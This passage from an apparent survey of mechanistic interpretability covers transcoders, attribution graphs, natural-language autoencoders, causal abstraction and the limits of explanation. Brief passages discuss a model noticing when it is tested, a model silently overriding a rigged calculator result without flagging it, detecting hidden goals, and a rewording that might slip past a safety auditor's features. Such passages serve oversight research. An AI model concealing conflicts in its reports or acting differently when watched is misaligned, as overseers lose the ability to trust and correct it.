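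Researchers measure how much an autoencoder loses by running the model with ĥ in place of h. In 2024 OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The same year, Wes Gurnee found that reconstruction errors in GPT-2 Small changed the model's predictions roughly two to four times as much as random errors of the same size. The part of the state that an autoencoder misses therefore matters more than its size suggests, as did the low-variance features that projections drop.

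### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network but not how the network gets from one state to the next. To describe that step, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts the output of a layer's perceptron from its input, again using a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders.

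Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of the perceptrons at that layer and all later ones. The training penalty levels off as a feature's activation grows, so each active feature adds roughly the same penalty.

They then replaced every perceptron in an 18-layer model with the transcoder and left attention running as usual. The largest version, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with over 80 per cent confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

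The figure is low partly because errors accumulate. The model has 17 perceptrons, and if each replacement had an independent 4 per cent chance of spoiling the prediction, about half of the predictions would be spoiled. The transcoder also learned from the original's hidden states, but when it runs in the original's place, its errors in earlier layers distort the states that later layers receive.

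Replacing less of the model can also limit the damage. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes adapters that approximate only how a model's perceptrons changed when developers trained it further to reason step by step. Researchers used them to find features that produce words of hesitation in the model's reasoning. Removing these features shortened the model's responses, often without reducing accuracy.

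To explain a single prediction, Ameisen and colleagues build a more accurate substitute that applies to only one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales its vectors, and hold both fixed in the substitute. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the perceptron's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The substitute's output then matches the original's exactly, but this is no evidence that its features are right, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

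With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, in which an earlier feature contributes

its activation × the weight of its connection to the later feature.

An attribution graph shows these contributions, from the words of the prompt through the features to the predicted token. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

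Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". To test this on the original model, they suppressed the Texas feature and added one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The answer probably wouldn't have changed this way if the original model had not used Texas in its computation.

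### What the graphs leave out

The error terms show where an explanation is incomplete. In one representative graph, paths that ran entirely through features accounted for 61 per cent of the influence on the output, compared with 37 per cent when the researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Such spelling is unusual in training data, and safety researchers would especially want to understand unusual requests like this.

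Holding attention fixed causes a problem that the error terms do not show. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why attention moved there, which is the interesting part. Similarly, when the model chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how it identified the right one.

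Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no feature was active on all 12. They often group such features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every case, they mislabeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as one that represented any sum ending in 5.

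The researchers checked the graphs more generally by changing features and measuring the effects. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same changes in the substitute and the original model, the effects one layer later had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the effect was strongest. The successful checks therefore support the broad outline of an explanation more than its details.

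### The right output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it the same way, just as different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list. This is called mechanistic unfaithfulness, and *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow completely.

In this example, the layer to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. If ReLU(z) means z when z is positive and zero otherwise, then

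|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A faithful transcoder needs two features for each number in the list, one for positive values and one for negative values. When Olah trained transcoders on random lists with many zeros, the transcoders learned this solution.

He then repeated one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. When p made up only 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised p as a whole and produced the whole answer. This happened because training penalises active features, and the faithful solution needs three of them for p, whereas the memorised one needs only one. The original layer does not treat p specially, so anyone who took the transcoder as a description of it would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised this list.

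The two mechanisms respond differently to small changes. Suppose the new feature adds its activation, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), to each of the first three outputs. For p the activation is 1, and all three outputs are correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the new feature gives 0.9 for all three. The substitute makes each output depend on inputs that don't affect it in the original layer.

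Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. He added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖².

The full tables would take too much computation for a large model, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same penalty on average. With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

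He presents these results as preliminary and notes two difficulties. A transcoder might match the Jacobian artificially by using features that are barely active but have large weights. And if a network uses superposition, its Jacobian contains interference that a good explanation should leave out. He also gives a reason for optimism. A transcoder has to match the network's true state after every step, and two sorting algorithms whose memory had to agree after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

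Cross-layer transcoders weaken this protection because an early feature can contribute directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests them on a logical task with a known solution. The transcoders replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. An online version of the paper attributes this to the training objective, which penalizes active features, so skipping a step can reduce the penalty. It also reports signs of the same behavior in real language models.

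A substitute with this fault could make a model that reasons from Dallas to Texas to Austin look like one that has memorised "Dallas, Austin". Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related problem on a prompt about capitals. Separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides how features for Copenhagen and Denmark may strengthen one another from layer to layer.

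Interventions on the original model can expose some of these errors. In Olah's example, changing x₂ in the layer itself would leave the first output unchanged, which would show that the layer doesn't use the memorised feature. But researchers have to make the right change, and a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku has too many features for them to test every connection.

### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

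Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask a narrower question that does not depend on what any feature means. They want to know whether a reconstruction preserves enough information to guarantee something about the original model's predictions. They replace the hidden state at one layer with its reconstruction and leave the rest of the model unchanged. From a separate sample of text, they collect the features that were active at least once, and the substitute may use only these. They then prove that

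loss of the original ≤ loss of the substitute + G + Δη.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, in bits per token. G is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full reconstruction. η is the chance that a new text needs a feature outside the collected set, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Mixing a little random guessing into every prediction keeps Δ finite.

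The researchers have to estimate the three terms on the right from samples, so they add a margin for sampling error. At 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 44 per cent of Δ with 100 samples and 4.4 per cent with 10,000.

They count a certificate as informative if its bound is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. They obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, later layers were much easier to certify because the autoencoder reconstructed them better and the remaining layers amplified its errors less. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small.

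This standard is low. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits. Suppose the original has a loss of 5 bits and the substitute 8, so the substitute typically gives the correct token an eighth of the probability that the original does. If the substitute is never better than the original and the collected features cover every text, the bound is 8 + 3 = 11 bits plus the sampling margin. With enough samples, the substitute would receive a certificate even though it predicts text far worse than the original.

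Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing the original model directly would give a tighter bound on its loss. But that bound would provide no information about the autoencoder, whereas theirs separates poor reconstruction from missing features. They do not claim to certify what the features mean or cause, and their guarantee covers only new text from the same source as the samples.

### Features that correlate and features that matter

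Researchers often choose features whose activity closely follows a behaviour, then strengthen or remove those features to try to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that how closely a feature's activity follows a behaviour generally cannot determine how strengthening or removing the feature will affect that behaviour.

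For example, suppose a model has two internal values, u and v, and on every natural prompt v equals u and the output is 2u. The model might compute 2u, 2v or u + v, and no record of natural prompts can show which. But setting v to zero would have no effect in the first case, remove the whole output in the second, and halve it in the third. Natural prompts show how a model responds only to the combinations of internal values they produce, and an intervention can create others. The coin in the first section had the same problem, since nobody could predict from its record what would happen when someone set the state.

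Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of an intervention from the model's gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each internal value. If Δ(H) is the change made to the internal state H, and F is the output, the estimate is the average over prompts of

Δ(H) · ∇F(H).

This takes one extra backward pass through the model for each prompt. It is accurate for small changes but may be wrong for large ones, because the gradient can change along the way.

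One study compared a gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing a feature with a linear probe, which predicts the effect from how the feature and the output vary together. It used eleven tasks and four pairs of models and autoencoders, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When removing a single feature had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens, which may explain part of its poor result. The probe also overestimated the size of effects, typically by a factor of tens to hundreds.

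For example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 per cent as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by a standard importance score barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 per cent, although that removal changed the model's internal state much less. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so the figures across all tasks are better evidence.

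The gradient method uses the same features, so the result is not evidence against sparse autoencoders themselves. The result also applies less to attribution graphs, which already use gradients to calculate their connections. A researcher with the full model can choose features by their estimated effects and then confirm those effects by intervening on the features.

### Explanations in ordinary English

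*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to label features by having the autoencoder write in English. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, takes a hidden state and writes a short description of it. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, estimates the hidden state from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original.

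They first train both on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text before each hidden state. Without this step, the verbalizer writes nonsense. They also penalise it for drifting too far from the style it learned. They measure success by the share of variance explained,

1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the hidden states),

which rises from about 0.3 or 0.4 after the first stage to between 0.6 and 0.8.

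The best argument for the method is what it has helped researchers find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, and even before vodka came up in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

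In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. The researchers also edited a description of a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making related changes. They reconstructed hidden states from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to the model's own state. The model then replaced "rabbit" with another word about half the time, usually "mouse" or "house".

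The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has read. Claims about the text's general theme are true more often than claims about details, and claims that recur over several tokens are true more often than those that appear once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) shows how weak the connection between reconstruction and truth can be. Its researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. One started from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false:

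| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Part of the explanation may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which contributes most to the reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more encouraging result from another experiment. When the starting summaries included declarations of love for ancient Carthage, training removed nearly all of them, because they took up space without helping the reconstruction. The researchers used a small model and a fifth as many documents as the original. Far more of the claims made by Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 are true, including 64 per cent of those about themes, although it explains less of the variance (0.61).

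Šekrst and Geld argue that more training would not remove the underlying problem, because reconstruction only requires a description to identify a state, not to explain what the state does. They imagine a description with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to recover the state, so replacing the second with a false account of the state's purpose might not lower the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but those were claims about the text, not about the model's processing.

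Šekrst and Geld also criticise *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's public announcement of the method, for presenting it as a way to turn Claude's thoughts into text. They accept that the technical paper is more careful. It recommends using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing these by other means, as it does with the training data and the calculator. The remaining objection is that such tests may not exist for the uses people most want, such as finding a hidden goal in a model.

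Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is a difficult case because nobody can observe it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Only two of 50 sampled ordinary coding sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or the format of a test would produce the same pattern. The evidence shows that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it does not show that this is a belief, as the descriptions say.

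They propose reporting what identifies a state separately from what the state is supposed to do, and marking the second as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. A researcher can test it with the editing method from the rhyme experiment, by changing only the claim about the state's purpose and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, the score does not support the claim. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the original model's state and check whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

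## Simple algorithms matched to a network: when a perfect match proves little

Interventions like the one that Šekrst and Geld proposed can also test a whole algorithm. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that the network might follow, decide which of the network's internal values correspond to each step, and check whether changing those values has the effect it would have in the algorithm. The algorithm is the reduced model, and the correspondence is the reduction map. This approach is called causal abstraction. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks from earlier work on causal models by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

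The requirement is closure extended to interventions. Let x be the network's hidden state partway through a calculation, f the rest of the network, F the rest of the algorithm, and M the reduction map. If i is a change to the network's state and j is the matching change to the algorithm, then

M(f(i(x))) = F(j(M(x))).

Intervening on the network and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening on the algorithm. When the intervention i changes nothing, this requirement is ordinary closure. The coin model in the first section matched its data but would fail this test.

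### Swapping a value between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. Correct answers alone can't establish this, because a network that computed b + c first would give the same answers.

The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and gets 6. A second input, (4, 6, 9), gives 19. The researcher then reruns the base input but replaces the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds s with its value from the second run. That value should be 4 + 6 = 10, so the hypothesis predicts an output of 10 + 3 = 13. Other possibilities give other answers:

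| What the replaced part really holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 13 |
| b + c | 16 |
| a + c | 15 |
| a alone | 9 |
| a + b + c | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

This swap is an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted output, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

A network may spread s across several hidden values. Suppose its hidden layer has two values, h₁ = s + 2c and h₂ = 2s − c, and its output is (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which equals s + c. Swapping only h₁ gives an output of 17.4, and swapping only h₂ gives 7.6. To change s without changing c, the researcher has to convert the hidden state into s = (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 and c = (2h₁ − h₂)/5, replace s, and convert back. This gives h₁ = 16, h₂ = 17 and an output of 13.

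The conversion, called an alignment map, must be reversible so that every changed state translates back into a state of the network. Nobody knows the right map for a real network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues train one, adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. They allow only maps that turn the axes while keeping them at right angles, which assumes that the network stores its variables along straight, perpendicular directions.

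### Letting the map do the work

Without that restriction, the adding network also passes the test for a strange algorithm that first computes r = a + b + 10c and then subtracts 9c. In the example, r is 100 for the second input, so the predicted output after the swap is 100 − 27 = 73. To make the swap in the network, we use a map that converts the hidden state into r and c, then set r to 100 and keep c at 3. Converting back gives s = 100 − 30 = 70, and the network outputs 70 + 3 = 73. The prediction is right for every pair of inputs, although the network never multiplies c by ten. This map is still linear, but its axes are not at right angles.

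Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the map can take any form, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, on five conditions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with pieces of text.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
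4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly.

The swapped values must also come from runs on real inputs, as they did above.

The second condition explains why the proof works. If every input produces a distinct hidden state, that state identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it, store that value in one coordinate, and keep everything else in the remaining ones. After a swap, the map converts the result into a hidden state that leads to the required output. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network only has to preserve information and respond when put in the right state. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition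 almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if its arithmetic is exact. They concede that the third can fail in theory.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first decides whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the person who has not just acted. They tested it on four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. With flexible, nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of all four sizes, whose weights were still random.

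Flexible maps can also hide a real finding. In another task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes when both pairs contained matching items or neither did. With linear maps, the score for an algorithm that checks each pair fell sharply at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped keeping the two comparisons separate. With nonlinear maps, the score was nearly perfect at every layer. The same algorithm scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50.

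The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. An algorithm that copied the first item scored only about 50 per cent on the trained network, even with a nonlinear map. The map could fit a sample of 1,000 swaps almost perfectly but could not do the same for a sample of 1.28 million, which suggests that the map was too small to represent the function the proof describes. A perfect score on a large sample therefore requires some regularity that the map can learn, though the untrained language models show that a network can have such a regularity without being able to do the task.

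### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several hypotheses can pass even when the researcher uses no map and swaps individual neurons. Suppose the adding network's hidden layer just stores a, b and c, and its output adds all three at once. Swapping the neurons for a and b gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, as expected if the network computes a + b first. Swapping those for b and c gives 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, as expected if it computes b + c first. Both hypotheses get a perfect score even though the network computes neither a + b nor b + c.

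Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how often this happens in a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A programmer could build XOR from simpler logical steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

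The researchers tried both of the usual ways to explain a network. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when the rest is removed, and then work out what each neuron in it does. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, 535.8 different assignments of logical steps to a circuit's neurons satisfied the closure condition, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that match it under interchange interventions. They tested only two of the 56 suitable algorithms, and both had perfect matches, 159 in total. Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they describe different calculations or place the same calculation in different neurons.

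The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. But the number fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, at least up to four, perhaps because fewer neurons were free for each. Language models are far larger than these networks and also do far more, so we cannot tell from these trends how many explanations one of their typical behaviours would have.

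Méloux and colleagues found the problem in a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that worked equally well. The researchers could not search the earlier layers, so they did not establish how many circuits the whole network had.

### A pathway the network does not normally use

An intervention can also succeed by making the network operate in an unusual way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens when researchers swap only one direction of a hidden state.

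Consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose one of its components holds two numbers, u and w. The number u is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use w, and would make "Paris" more likely if w were 1, but w is 0 for both prompts. This component therefore has no role in the answer, which other components compute.

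Suppose a researcher swaps only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal, where u and w are equal. The Eiffel Tower's state, (1, 0), has the diagonal part (0.5, 0.5), and the Colosseum's state, (−1, 0), has the diagonal part (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing the Colosseum's diagonal part with the Eiffel Tower's turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). Since w is now 1, the model may answer "Paris" for the Colosseum, and the researcher would conclude that the diagonal stores the landmark's location. But swapping the whole component would have changed the state to (1, 0), leaving w at 0 and the answer unchanged.

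The diagonal combines two directions. The prompts differ along the first, but it has no effect. The second, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, has an effect, but the value along it normally stays the same. They expect such combinations to be common in a transformer's perceptrons, because many directions in a perceptron's hidden layer have no effect on the next step. In GPT-2 Small, for example, each perceptron reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect.

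They found a real case in the task with two names. Using the method Geiger and colleagues propose, they trained a direction that seemed to encode the position of a name, in a layer that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did carry this information, and confirmed its role by tracing how the model used it. Swapping along one direction is therefore not always misleading, but a change in the output does not prove that the model normally uses that direction.

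Researchers can change what a model says about a landmark by altering one layer's weights. Peter Hase and colleagues found that this works about as well in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Dormant directions may explain this, since Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating one.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. Méloux and colleagues report that they also argued that the explanations still allow researchers to predict and control the model. This is a good defence for someone who wants to change the model's answers, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answers when nobody intervenes, since in the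 example it never uses w. The two sides hold similar views, and Geiger is also an author of the later conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

### Limiting the map

The most direct response to Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. This makes the linear result seem more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize that intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have supplied part of the solution.

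A linear map can also miss variables that a network uses. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and other researchers have found numbers arranged along a helix. Researchers can allow more complex maps to capture such cases, but there is no agreed limit on the complexity. They had the same dispute about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a hidden state, and never settled it. Some proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together, which shows the trade-off but leaves readers to decide how much complexity to allow.

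Simple maps don't prevent the other problems either. The illusion Makelov and colleagues described can arise with only one direction, and Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations even when they assigned logical steps to individual neurons.

### Testing on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues also trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Even a complex map failed this test for the untrained model with 410 million parameters, while for the trained model the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The untrained model's earlier perfect score had apparently depended on the map learning particular names. Ordinary tests did not reveal this because their new sentences used the same names as the training sentences.

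Testing on new inputs can therefore expose a map that has memorised its examples, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that make the same prediction for every input and every permitted swap, as in the network that stores a, b and c. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little left to test. When new inputs do matter, researchers have to guess which kind will reveal a fault.

Formal verification avoids some of this guesswork by covering every state in a region instead of a sample. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply it to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders of the previous section. They draw a box around the hidden states that a sentence and its rewordings produce at one layer. A verifier then calculates a limit δ on how much any entry of the substitute's output can differ from the true value, for every state in the box. The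 calculation overestimates the range of possible outputs at each step, so the true error may be smaller than δ.

For the autoencoder at one early layer of GPT-2, they could guarantee a δ below 1. This is not very reassuring, because rewording a sentence can change the model's hidden state by a similar amount. The errors grew in later layers, and a search for bad cases confirmed that the verifier was not simply overestimating them. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's limit as part of the objective reduced δ by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

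The features were also unstable in tests on actual rewordings. These tests measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after a change, where 1 means identical sets. Replacing a single word with a synonym lowered the overlap in the worst layer to 0.27 for GPT-2's autoencoder and to between 0.37 and 0.70 for the other substitutes tested. Some of this may reflect a real change in GPT-2, since it predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of these replacements.

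The paper's opening example warrants more caution. In it, a request to "culture" a sample loses its biological features after a trivial rewording, so a safety auditor might let it through. The researchers found this case by searching the hidden states around the rewordings, and did not show that any actual sentence produces the state they found.

Their guarantee applies to one layer at a time. To extend it to a whole model, they would have to show that every state leaving one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small for this. A small δ guarantees that the outputs are close, but not that the labels or the mechanism are right.

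### Choosing the simplest explanation

When several explanations pass every test, a researcher might prefer the simplest. This would rule out the algorithm that adds 10c and subtracts 9c, but it would not decide between computing a + b first and computing b + c first, which are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

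Finding the simplest explanation may also be impractical. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the full network, either on one input or on all of them. This means that if P ≠ NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

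One of their proofs converts a well-known hard problem into a question about circuits. The problem is to decide whether a diagram of points and links contains k points that are all linked to one another. They build a network with a neuron for each point, a neuron for each link, and two more for the input and output. A circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons is enough to reproduce the output exactly when such a group exists. For a group of four points, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the problem about points, for which nobody has found a fast general method.

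Looking only for small circuits does not avoid the difficulty. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 8 trillion groups of five, and over 160 times as many groups of six. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, if a second widely believed conjecture (FPT ≠ W[1]) is true, the time any method needs must depend on higher and higher powers of the network's size as the circuit gets larger.

Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. No efficient method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and none can do so for every percentage margin a researcher might choose, however small. These results do not rule out an efficient method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

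The theorems apply to perceptrons with a yes-or-no output, and transformers contain similar networks. They concern the hardest cases, which the proofs construct, so circuits in trained networks may be easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for methods that use knowledge of a particular network's structure, or designing networks that are easier to analyse. Existing methods find circuits in language models, but they rely on shortcuts that cannot guarantee a circuit is the smallest possible.

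Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. In the network that stores a, b and c, this would show that a and b are still separate, which would count against both hypotheses about sums. For a large language model, researchers would have to account for every hidden value or show that it makes no difference.

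## Can a complex system have a short and true description? The opposing views

A description of every hidden value in a large language model could be as long as the model and no easier to understand. Most people who simplify a complex system want a much shorter description that is still true. Researchers disagree about whether the most complex systems have such descriptions, and some doubt that truth is the right test of a description.

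### Systems without a shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without following every orbit in between. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many natural systems allow no such shortcut. He calls these systems computationally irreducible, which means the fastest way to learn what one will do after a million steps is to work through all million steps. In his view, this is why complex systems are so hard to model.

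Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives a result for each of the eight possible triples, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some rules soon settle down or repeat themselves, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram hypothesised that most of the complicated ones are irreducible. The best-established case is rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can.

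Rule 110 has a short and true description. A 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours are 1, and a 0 becomes 1 only if its right-hand neighbour is 1. But there is no faster way to calculate the rule's result than applying it step by step. A language model is almost the opposite, since it takes an enormous file to specify but needs only a fixed number of layers to predict the next token. Irreducibility therefore concerns how long a prediction takes, and implies little about how long a description must be.

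Irreducibility may still matter for an AI system that acts over many steps. Wolfram himself connects it with machine learning in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the behaviour of a very capable AI in its surroundings will plausibly be irreducible, so the most efficient way to predict it will be to run it in those exact surroundings. The evidence for this is mostly analogy with ecology and neuroscience. For example, the essay blames irreducibility for the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain. But Peter Dayan, the neuroscientist it quotes, called the project's goal premature, which is a much weaker criticism.

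### Unpredictable in detail, predictable in outline

An irreducible system may still obey a useful law at a coarser level. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such laws in all 256 automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single symbol, and searched for a rule for how the symbols change. One step of the new rule had to match N steps of the automaton exactly.

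One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples is rule 146, whose patterns look random. Under this rule, a 1 stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1, and a 0 becomes 1 only if exactly one neighbour is 1. They grouped the cells into blocks of three, writing 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. The blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step.

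We can check this by working backwards through the possible triples. Three 1s in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine, which make up three full blocks. A stretch of ten full blocks therefore shrinks by two blocks every three steps and is gone after 15 steps. No new full block forms outside such a stretch, whatever the surrounding cells do. The law is short and exact, but it gives no information about the smaller patterns.

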